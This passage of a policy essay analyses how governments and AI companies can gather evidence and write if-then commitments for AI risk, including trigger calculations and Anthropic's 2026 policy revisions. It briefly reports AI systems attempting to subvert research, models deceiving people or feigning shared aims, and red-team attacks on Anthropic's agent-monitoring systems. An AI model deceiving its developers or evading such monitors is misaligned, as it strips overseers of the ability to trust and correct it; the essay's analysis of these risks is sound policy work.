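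Cotra called METR's report on Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and a much bigger update than the Hugging Face attack. Governments have responded more strongly to the attack, which led to a lawsuit and contributed to a planned European investigation. There has been no comparable official response to the estimate that AI is doubling the pace of its own development.

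The difference is understandable, because the break-in had a victim, a date and a company that admitted what had happened, and courts and regulators have procedures for dealing with such events. A growth rate gives nobody grounds to sue, especially when it might be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. A subpoena would at least let legislators see the evidence that readers of METR's report can't, though they might still not know what to do with it.

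A government calculating its chances should start the warning interval when the evidence is clear enough to make institutions act. If experts become convinced 24 months before the point of no return, on average, and the 24-month response begins immediately, the chance of finishing in time is 0.37. If governments need another year to be persuaded before the response can begin, the chance falls to 0.22.

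The 2026 cases support Yudkowsky's claim that the signs would remain open to dispute, but his expectation that people wouldn't act until it was nearly over looks too pessimistic. California took about four months to sue, and the Commission took about five to plan its investigations. The White House Accord came about two months after the attack, though it is unclear how much the attack contributed to it.

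These responses were fairly quick, but none required a new treaty or new hardware. The accord was voluntary, California could use its courts, and the Commission had gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI in August, more than five years after it first proposed the law.

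## Gathering evidence and building capacity before deciding

A government that isn't ready to commit to a safety measure can still prepare to respond as quickly as California and the European Commission did. It can fund the collection of evidence and do the slow parts of the measure before the evidence is clear.

METR's study of Anthropic produced evidence that another year of watching public benchmarks might not have provided. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

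Getting evidence a month sooner improves the chance of finishing in time as much as shortening the lead time by a month. In the earlier illustration, the average warning was 24 months and a 24-month response had a 0.37 chance of being ready in time. That chance would rise to 0.47 if the evidence came six months earlier or the response took six months less. Shortening the lead time is often the safer investment, because a study can end inconclusively, while a finished chip design remains useful.

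Preparation can change which choice is best. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to put SL5 security in place within six months. In the worked example, a six-month response would have a 0.78 chance of being ready, above the 0.74 needed to make waiting better than committing at once. But the whole measure costs 10 in that example, so preparing and then waiting is cheaper than committing at once only if preparation uses less than about 1.3 of the 10. If the measure costs 20, preparation can use up to about 11. Preparing first therefore makes most sense for expensive measures. If a measure is cheap, the government might as well implement it fully at once.

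### The shortage of tests that models fail

A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it. Developers have relied on such failures to argue that new models are safe enough to release, but models now fail too few tests for this argument to work well.

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an upper bound of 66 hours, as Cotra reported. METR therefore couldn't use the test to rule out that the model could do a task that takes a person a full working week.

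Opus 4.6 also reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. The company instead asked 16 of its own researchers, who said Opus 4.6 couldn't either. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

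Harder tests are possible, but they are quickly becoming more expensive. In 2024, the $100,000 cost of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, shocked many academics. If METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and had two people attempt each one to set a human baseline, the attempts would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

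The cost also grows with the models' abilities. To keep its tasks equally far ahead of the models, METR would need twice as many human hours each time the time horizon doubled. Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the cost would rise from $1 million to $10 million in a year, and to $100 million a year later. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and that money has to pay for all its work. Spending more wouldn't speed up a single attempt either. A 320-hour task takes a person eight weeks, during which the models' time horizons would grow by about 40%.

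### What the alternatives can rule out

| Method | Cost and speed | What it could rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tests with human baselines | Over $1 million for 50 tasks of 32 hours, and months of work | That a model can do those tasks, until a model passes |
| Trials of people working with and without AI | Many skilled participants, and often months of work | That the models in the trial have a large effect on that kind of work |
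| Unsolved problems | Cheap to set, but checking the answers can be slow | Very little |
| Forecasting panels | Fairly cheap, and possible within weeks | Nothing directly |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | A few staff for weeks or months at each company | That a company's internal data show a large acceleration |

Trials are the most direct way to measure whether AI makes people more productive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that trials compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If people working with AI did clearly better than AI alone, people would still be contributing, which would be evidence that those tasks are not fully automated. Chan and colleagues rate such trials as moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and results are hard to compare when different people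 take part each year. Trials also go out of date, because on the current trend the time horizon of the newest models would roughly quadruple during a seven-month trial. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes work on better ways to assess how much AI accelerates research.

Testing AI models on unsolved problems requires no human baseline. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so the fairest way to compare several models is to test them on a new batch of problems at the same time. Solving one shows that a model has a new ability, but failing is much weaker evidence about what it can do, because people have failed too and the problem may have no solution.

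Forecasting panels are useful for deciding what to prepare for, but their forecasts are limited by what their members know. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, said in its introduction that AI might match people at months-long research projects "in under a decade" if recent trends held. If METR's current trend held, the time horizon would reach three months of work in about 15 months, although real research is harder than METR's well-specified tasks.

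Inside access seems to produce the most useful evidence for the effort. METR's work at Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, a third of what the human baselines for those 50 tasks would take, and it changed many forecasters' minds. Shorter visits can be useful too. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and an employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

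The main weakness is that the company decides what outsiders may see and publish. At Anthropic, METR kept the right to disclose that the company had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on that information, so readers can at least judge how much they are taking on trust.

### Studies that could distinguish a ceiling from a stalled method

A study of how capable AI can become is worth funding if its result would help show whether AI has reached a real limit or developers have merely exhausted one method. The best evidence of this kind is a proof of the best possible performance on a task, like the one for matrix multiplication. Such a proof is conclusive, but it covers only that task, and nobody can prove a similar limit for running a company or deceiving a government.

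The next best study would measure the returns to computing power while keeping the method fixed. A developer would train a series of models in the same way, each with ten times as much computation as the last, and test them on tasks hard enough that scores could keep rising. This would help explain a slowdown that otherwise looks like a ceiling. For example, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than a company's total computation while it is a small share of that total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total, so progress may slow even though the method still works.

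Chan and colleagues propose also measuring how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same performance. If larger training runs brought little improvement but the computation needed for a given score kept halving, researchers would still be finding better methods. If both kinds of progress stopped, and several unrelated methods levelled off at about the same performance, a real ceiling would be much more likely. Davidson raises the possibility that some new algorithms work only at large scale, so the experiments would have to include large models. That would make the experiments expensive, and probably only the leading developers could run them.

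Studies of transfer would test whether training on checkable tasks, such as coding, also improves work that needs judgment. Newsroom America calls this the central question about METR's latest results. A lack of transfer would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had stalled, but it couldn't show that AI must remain below human ability, because people already do this work. The studies would need judges who don't know which answers came from AI, and a scale that can register small improvements.

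Tracking how far AI has automated AI research is most useful for estimating how soon AI will become more capable, and least useful for estimating how capable it can become. Chan and colleagues list 14 metrics for this, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power between activities, how much they spend on computation relative to staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Several of the metrics only require companies to organise data they already have.

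No single metric is enough. Faster coding, for instance, doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If researchers spend half their time coding and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding would let them complete only twice as many projects. Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined how such bottlenecks affect what can be inferred about Anthropic researchers' productivity from the company's greater output of code. Measurements of overall progress are more informative. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but doesn't rule out a later bottleneck.

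A government with a limited research budget should probably pay for tracking first, even though it ranks last as evidence about the ceiling. Tracking is cheap and helps estimate the latest start date, which matters for several decisions that are already urgent. The experiments with computing power are more useful for deciding about a halt, because that decision depends more on the ceiling.

### Policies that produce evidence

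Governments can make more evidence available without first deciding how dangerous AI is. They could encourage developers to test models before release and to publish the conditions of any outside test, including who paid for it, how much access the testers had and whether they could publish unfavourable results. Governments could also collect reports of harm after release, much as the US government does for attacks on critical infrastructure. This information is scarce. A 2024 transparency index of 14 major AI companies found that they disclosed least about how people used their models.

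Legal protection for outside researchers would also help. To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, a researcher has to try to get around its safeguards, but many companies' terms of service forbid this. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour that would protect good-faith research from bans and lawsuits. Computer security researchers already have similar protections in the US.

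These policies would reveal more about current harms than about how capable AI can become. To learn about future capabilities, governments would need data from inside the companies, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. A total could show that companies were shifting their computing power from training to AI researchers without revealing any one company's plans. But it could also hide that one company was far ahead of the others.

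### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock combine many of these ideas in the strategy they call radical optionality. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could transform society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and there is a real possibility of this within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
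3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

A preview of the essay lists a fifth claim, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version omits it, which makes the argument stronger because a pessimist can accept the other four. Winter and Bullock still rely on a similar belief, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, when they reject strict regulation now.

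Some of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments better information, including reporting requirements, independent audits, government testing of models and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects only certain whistleblowers, such as employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that covers other employees and applies even when a company has broken no law. Other measures would let governments act faster. Governments could pay AI experts more, keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies, and let agencies update the definition of a frontier model. Winter and Bullock also want better security for model weights, since a government can't control a model that a rival has stolen.

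Some options are worth keeping open. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which in one version would have lasted ten years. Winter and Bullock think a broad ban on state laws would have been hard to reverse and unlikely to be followed soon by federal rules, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

The strategy does little to prepare for an international limit on training. Winter and Bullock oppose such a limit, and their list of measures doesn't include verification hardware. A government that adopted the whole list would be much better prepared to regulate its own companies, but could still need five years to build a way to check a rival's data centres.

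### Objections to preparing first

The capacity might go unused. Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stopped well short of transforming society, but reply that the loss would be mainly taxpayers' money. They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", even on a policy with a 95% chance of being wasted. That goes too far, because a policy with a 5% chance of success is worth paying for only if success is worth more than 20 times its cost, and "some positive impact" may not be worth that much. Their argument is much stronger for cheap measures, such as the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, which they estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

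Libertarians worry that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes he can't promise this won't happen. He relies on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and leaves out broader emergency powers partly because a government could abuse them. One reader objected that the US Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often regulated technology companies. Presidential supervision is a weak safeguard if the president is the one misusing the agency. This is a good reason to begin with testing and reporting, which give an agency little power to punish anyone.

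Reporting also carries risks. Public disclosure can reveal trade secrets, detailed tracking of researchers' time can invade their privacy, and broad whistleblower rules might make it easier to take confidential information. Winter and Bullock propose publishing only information that wouldn't harm competition and sending the rest to a government office that can protect it. They note that AI companies did not object to the basic idea of the Biden administration's rule, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would have to report and how often. But every organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers did not access sensitive information.

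Preparation can also substitute for a decision. Politicians who have funded a testing institute can say that they are dealing with AI, and they can always wait for another study. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules can support these measures and keep campaigning for more. That is true, but the measures don't settle when a government should use its new capacity, which another of Bullock's readers called the harder problem. The essay recommends rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, but doesn't say what the condition should be.

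## Writing commitments that take effect when evidence arrives

Winter and Bullock do not specify what should trigger a prepared rule. A government or company that decides this in advance makes an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay deployment or development until they are.

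His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. People can agree to this even if they disagree about how capable AI can become. Those who expect this capability soon will expect important safeguards soon, while those who think AI will never have it will expect the commitment to require little more than tests.

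OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks along these lines by 2024. OpenAI pledged not to deploy a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk was still "critical". Anthropic tied capabilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), increasingly strict sets of protections modelled on the rules for handling dangerous microbes. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities but planned to choose the safeguards case by case.

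### What a working commitment needs

A commitment needs a trigger that people can observe. The ideal test of Karnofsky's example would check whether novices with a laboratory and the AI could make the weapon, but nobody can run that test safely. Developers mostly use written questions that are much easier than the real task, so a pass shows only that a model may be getting close. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with the safeguards taking effect when tests suggest that the capability is near.

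Whether a trigger fires can depend on which measure it uses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Staff put their speed-up at about 12 times, but METR estimates that the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast. A trigger set at "four times faster" would have fired on code output and on staff estimates, but not on the pace of capability progress, which matters most for safety.

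Someone independent has to judge whether the trigger has fired. METR is fairly well placed to do this. It relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors. But the founders get 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

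The response has to be ready when the trigger is met, and the commitment has to be hard to back out of. A law can impose fines for backing out. A company could bind itself more loosely by publishing any change to its policy six months before the change takes effect, or by letting an outside body veto changes.

### Calculating the trigger

The trigger should be far enough below the danger level for the response to be ready in time. If the danger level is *D*, the lead time is *t* and AI's time horizon doubles every *d* months, the trigger is

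*D* / 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose a safety measure takes 18 months to build and must be working by the time AI has a horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times while people build the measure, so the trigger for starting work is a horizon of 167/32, or about 5 hours. If growth slowed to a doubling every seven months, the trigger would be about 28 hours. The 167-hour danger level is only illustrative, because nobody knows which horizon would be dangerous.

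| Lead time | Example | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Hiring external auditors | 94 hours | 124 hours |
| 6 months | Switching on SL5 security after finishing the slow steps | 53 hours | 92 hours |
| 18 months | The measure above | 5 hours | 28 hours |
| 5 years | Data-centre verification | 6 seconds | 26 minutes |

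Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. They passed the 5-hour trigger around the end of 2025, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was just over five hours. On the faster trend they will reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, so a measure that takes 18 months and starts today would be more than eight months late. On the slower trend it would be ready just in time.

A wrong guess about growth can therefore put a measure many months off schedule. If planners set the trigger at 28 hours and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the measure will be almost nine months late. If they set it at 5 hours and growth slows to doubling every seven months, the measure will be ready 17 months early. For a measure that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, being early is clearly better than being late.

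The simple formula also assumes that people learn the true horizon immediately, but the public learned nearly four months late that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold. Adding a four-month delay to the 18 months lowers the trigger from 5 hours to 2.4 hours. If the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, the trigger falls to about one hour.

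The calculation doesn't give a usable trigger for a five-year project. The six-second figure means little because no trend this fast has lasted five years, and any horizon low enough to give five years' warning would have been too low to convince anyone. So planners have to start such a project based on a forecast. If they do the slow work first, they can wait much longer for a trigger, which is why finishing most of SL5 in advance raises its trigger to a horizon of 53 hours.

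### How triggers have failed

Some triggers can't be measured reliably. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in the scale of training. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict the buffer confidently with its techniques. It relied on rough estimates and judged the added risk minimal. In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had become too capable for the company's tests of automated research, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

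Companies can also move a threshold as they approach it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 protections by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024, so the change was at least seven months old. But in May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, when it had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

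Moving a threshold is sometimes right, because the people who set it knew less. But when the company that benefits makes the change, outsiders have trouble telling a correction from an excuse. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes asking what people would have promised in 2020 and behaving as if they had promised it. It argues that they would have promised to pause if AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims, which models have since done or nearly done. This is a useful check on shifting standards, but anyone choosing 2020's thresholds today knows which ones AI has crossed. People in 2020 might equally have chosen passing a law exam as a threshold, and that turned out not to be dangerous.

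A company may also weaken its promise because its rivals never made one. This happened to the best-known framework in 2026.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic then changed the policy five times in less than five months.

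| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Rewrote the policy as version 3.0, with safety roadmaps and regular risk reports |
| 2 April | Specified that a threshold about doubling meant AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and that the company was still free to pause |
| 29 April | Let its trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 26 May | Revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
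| 8 July | Put version 3.4 into effect |
| 26 October | Warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
| 10 November | Stated that it had met the threshold |

The biggest change came in February, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".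 Even its own roadmap contains public goals rather than "hard commitments".

Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The observed or expected doubling described earlier, which means two years' progress in one, also meets the threshold. If larger training runs and better algorithms together used to produce a ninefold improvement in a year, double the rate would produce an 81-fold improvement. The earlier policy also had a threshold for automating entry-level research, the one that Anthropic had found hard to rule out. Version 3.4 doesn't, though it suggests that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

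*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's successive filings to investors. The 10 November filing relied on expected rather than observed progress. The day before, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

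Acting on a forecast was sensible. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built its current models, so waiting for them means reacting late. The evidence about July was ambiguous even with internal data. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then. But a forecast is harder to check, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish.

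The threshold was met, but the planned response allowed development to continue. The company's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, recording all critical AI development and having AI search the records for problems, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It had finished at least one part early. By 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had an automated system that was at least as good at finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards as the outsiders it pays to do so. Under the industry recommendations, which are much stricter, a developer should make a strong case that neither state-backed thieves, nor its own chief executive, nor the models themselves could cause a catastrophe.

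It is unclear whether the 2025 policy would have stopped development in November, since that depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. The policy would at least have made the company argue that they were. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The damage to its reputation was evidently not enough to prevent the change.

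Anthropic's reasoning is stronger when applied to a pause than to protecting model weights, because protecting weights reduces the risk of theft whatever rivals do. The company has accepted some delay for that protection, postponing training of a new model by more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to improve models more slowly, while METR was finding that the company's own pace had doubled.

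Anthropic also promises to follow the industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If every company made only this promise, each could wait for the others forever. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect only once at least 11 parties, accounting for two thirds of consumption, had ratified it. AI companies could similarly sign a pledge that binds all of them once the last major developer joins.

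### Designing better triggers

A forecast would be more convincing if it came from an outside panel with confidential access to company data. The panel could meet every three months and publish the chance that AI will reach the danger level before a measure could be ready if work on it began at the next meeting. For a measure that takes 18 months to prepare, this is the chance of AI reaching that level within 21 months. The commitment would take effect when the chance passed an agreed figure, such as 10%. The panel could still be wrong, and companies might withhold data from it. A refusal to provide data should therefore also trigger the commitment.

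A commitment can reverse the burden of proof, so that a safety measure goes ahead unless someone produces good evidence that AI capability has a low ceiling. An ordinary if-then commitment does nothing while the evidence is unclear, which suits whoever wants to carry on without the measure. The sensible default is whatever the decision-maker would choose without any evidence. In the worked example, a measure that costs 10 should go ahead unless there is strong evidence of a low ceiling, while a halt that costs 40 should wait for evidence of danger.

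The main objection to reversing the burden of proof is that nobody can prove AI will never improve, so the commitment might never end. The commitment should state what would end it. One possible standard is that progress on several kinds of test has slowed for two years, at several companies, while spending kept growing. Anyone who thought the measure unnecessary would then have a reason to fund those tests and publish the results. Anthropic's industry recommendations apply the same principle to safety by requiring developers to argue that their systems are safe. The company acknowledges that people will disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide.

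If a rule regulates the wrong thing, having it expire after three years limits how long the mistake lasts. But the rule might expire just as people need it, and companies that expect it to lapse can delay compliance. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforcement, so letting a whole law expire would be wasteful. It is better to keep the agency and its powers and let only the details expire, such as a threshold for training computation.

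**Building in stages.** Suppose a measure costs 10, of which 2 pays for a design and 8 for installation. The government starts the design at once and checks for a plateau before it pays for the rest. With the more reliable plateau signal from the worked example, there is a 0.59 chance of seeing a plateau and cancelling the installation. The expected cost is

2 + 0.41 × 8 + 0.03 × 100 = 8.3

where 0.03 is the chance of seeing a plateau although the ceiling is high. Committing to everything at the start costs 10. Waiting for the signal before doing anything would cost 7.1, but only if the evidence came early enough to design and install the measure afterwards. Building in stages keeps more than half of the saving and loses no time, provided that the signal arrives before the design is finished.

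Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit caps how fast a firm may scale up, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. This doesn't require anyone to know the danger level. It would also make other triggers more useful. If a limit kept the doubling time at seven months instead of 3.6, the trigger for the 18-month measure would rise from 5 hours to 28. But a limit that applied to only one country would mostly help its rivals, and an international one would need the verification system that states don't yet have.

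### Matching the response to the domain

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises governments to use different evidence for different policies:

- Security measures should respond to what models can do in tests, before anyone deploys them. A model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists.
- Support for research, skills and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
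- Help for workers can respond to measured job losses and changes in wages. But retraining schemes and benefit systems take years to set up, so governments have to build them first.

RAND suggests that planners revise their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research. These triggers would come late for some measures. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work, just over one doubling below the illustrative danger level of 167 hours. At the current rate, AI would reach that level in less than four months, which is enough time to hire auditors but not to build secure data centres.

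RAND also warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

Circumstances are hard to foresee, which is a good reason to keep automatic responses small and reversible. Governments' inaction at past milestones is weaker evidence against triggers, because they had not agreed beforehand to act. A trigger could automatically start a short measure, such as closer inspection of the largest training runs, and require legislators to hold a public vote within 60 days on whether to do anything more drastic.

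### A sample plan for four measures

The plan below is for a government that accepts the figures in the worked example, with a 0.3 chance of a high ceiling and a loss of 100 if it is unprepared.

| Measure | Decision in December 2026 | What would change the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security for model weights | Start now | Strong evidence of a low ceiling would cancel only the most expensive protections |
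| Verification hardware for data centres | Build in stages | Evidence of a ceiling that meets the agreed standard would stop the next stage |
| An international halt to large training runs | Wait for a trigger | A panel's estimate above 40% that AI will reach the danger level |
| A permanent training limit, fixed in law as a number of operations | Leave out | Evidence that training computation had become a reliable, lasting measure of danger |

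Securing model weights doesn't need a trigger, because companies already have models worth stealing. The government should begin the slow steps, such as chip design and staff vetting, and pay companies for protections that benefit the public more than the company. An independent team should try to steal the weights every year, since a company's own account of its security is hard to trust.

For verification, the government would fund several prototypes in 2027, test them jointly with a rival state, then pay for chip designs and later for installation. The burden of proof is reversed, so each stage goes ahead unless the evidence meets the standard for a ceiling on AI capability. The government would also stop if neither side trusted the other's equipment after two serious attempts at the joint test, because installing more of it would waste money.

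A halt is costly but reversible if all sides stop together, so it can wait for stronger evidence. The 40% figure is the halt's cost of 40 divided by the loss of 100. The panel should meet at least every three months, because at the current rate time horizons grow by about 80% in three months and more than triple in six. If the trigger fires, the participating states would halt large training runs for six months and then vote on whether to continue. A state that wanted to leave early would have to give 90 days' notice and keep its data centres open to inspectors during that time, so the others could respond.

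These commitments leave out the fixed limit because the halt offers similar protection and is easier to correct. A computation limit set today would probably miss efficient models within a few years, as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations missed DeepSeek's. The government could still decide which companies to inspect by how much computation they use, with a threshold that expires every year unless an agency renews it.

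The halt might be needed before the verification hardware is ready. The states should therefore agree now on what they would use in the meantime, such as power sensors, inspections of the largest sites and protection for whistleblowers. These methods would miss some cheating, so an early halt should cover only the largest training runs, which are the hardest to hide.
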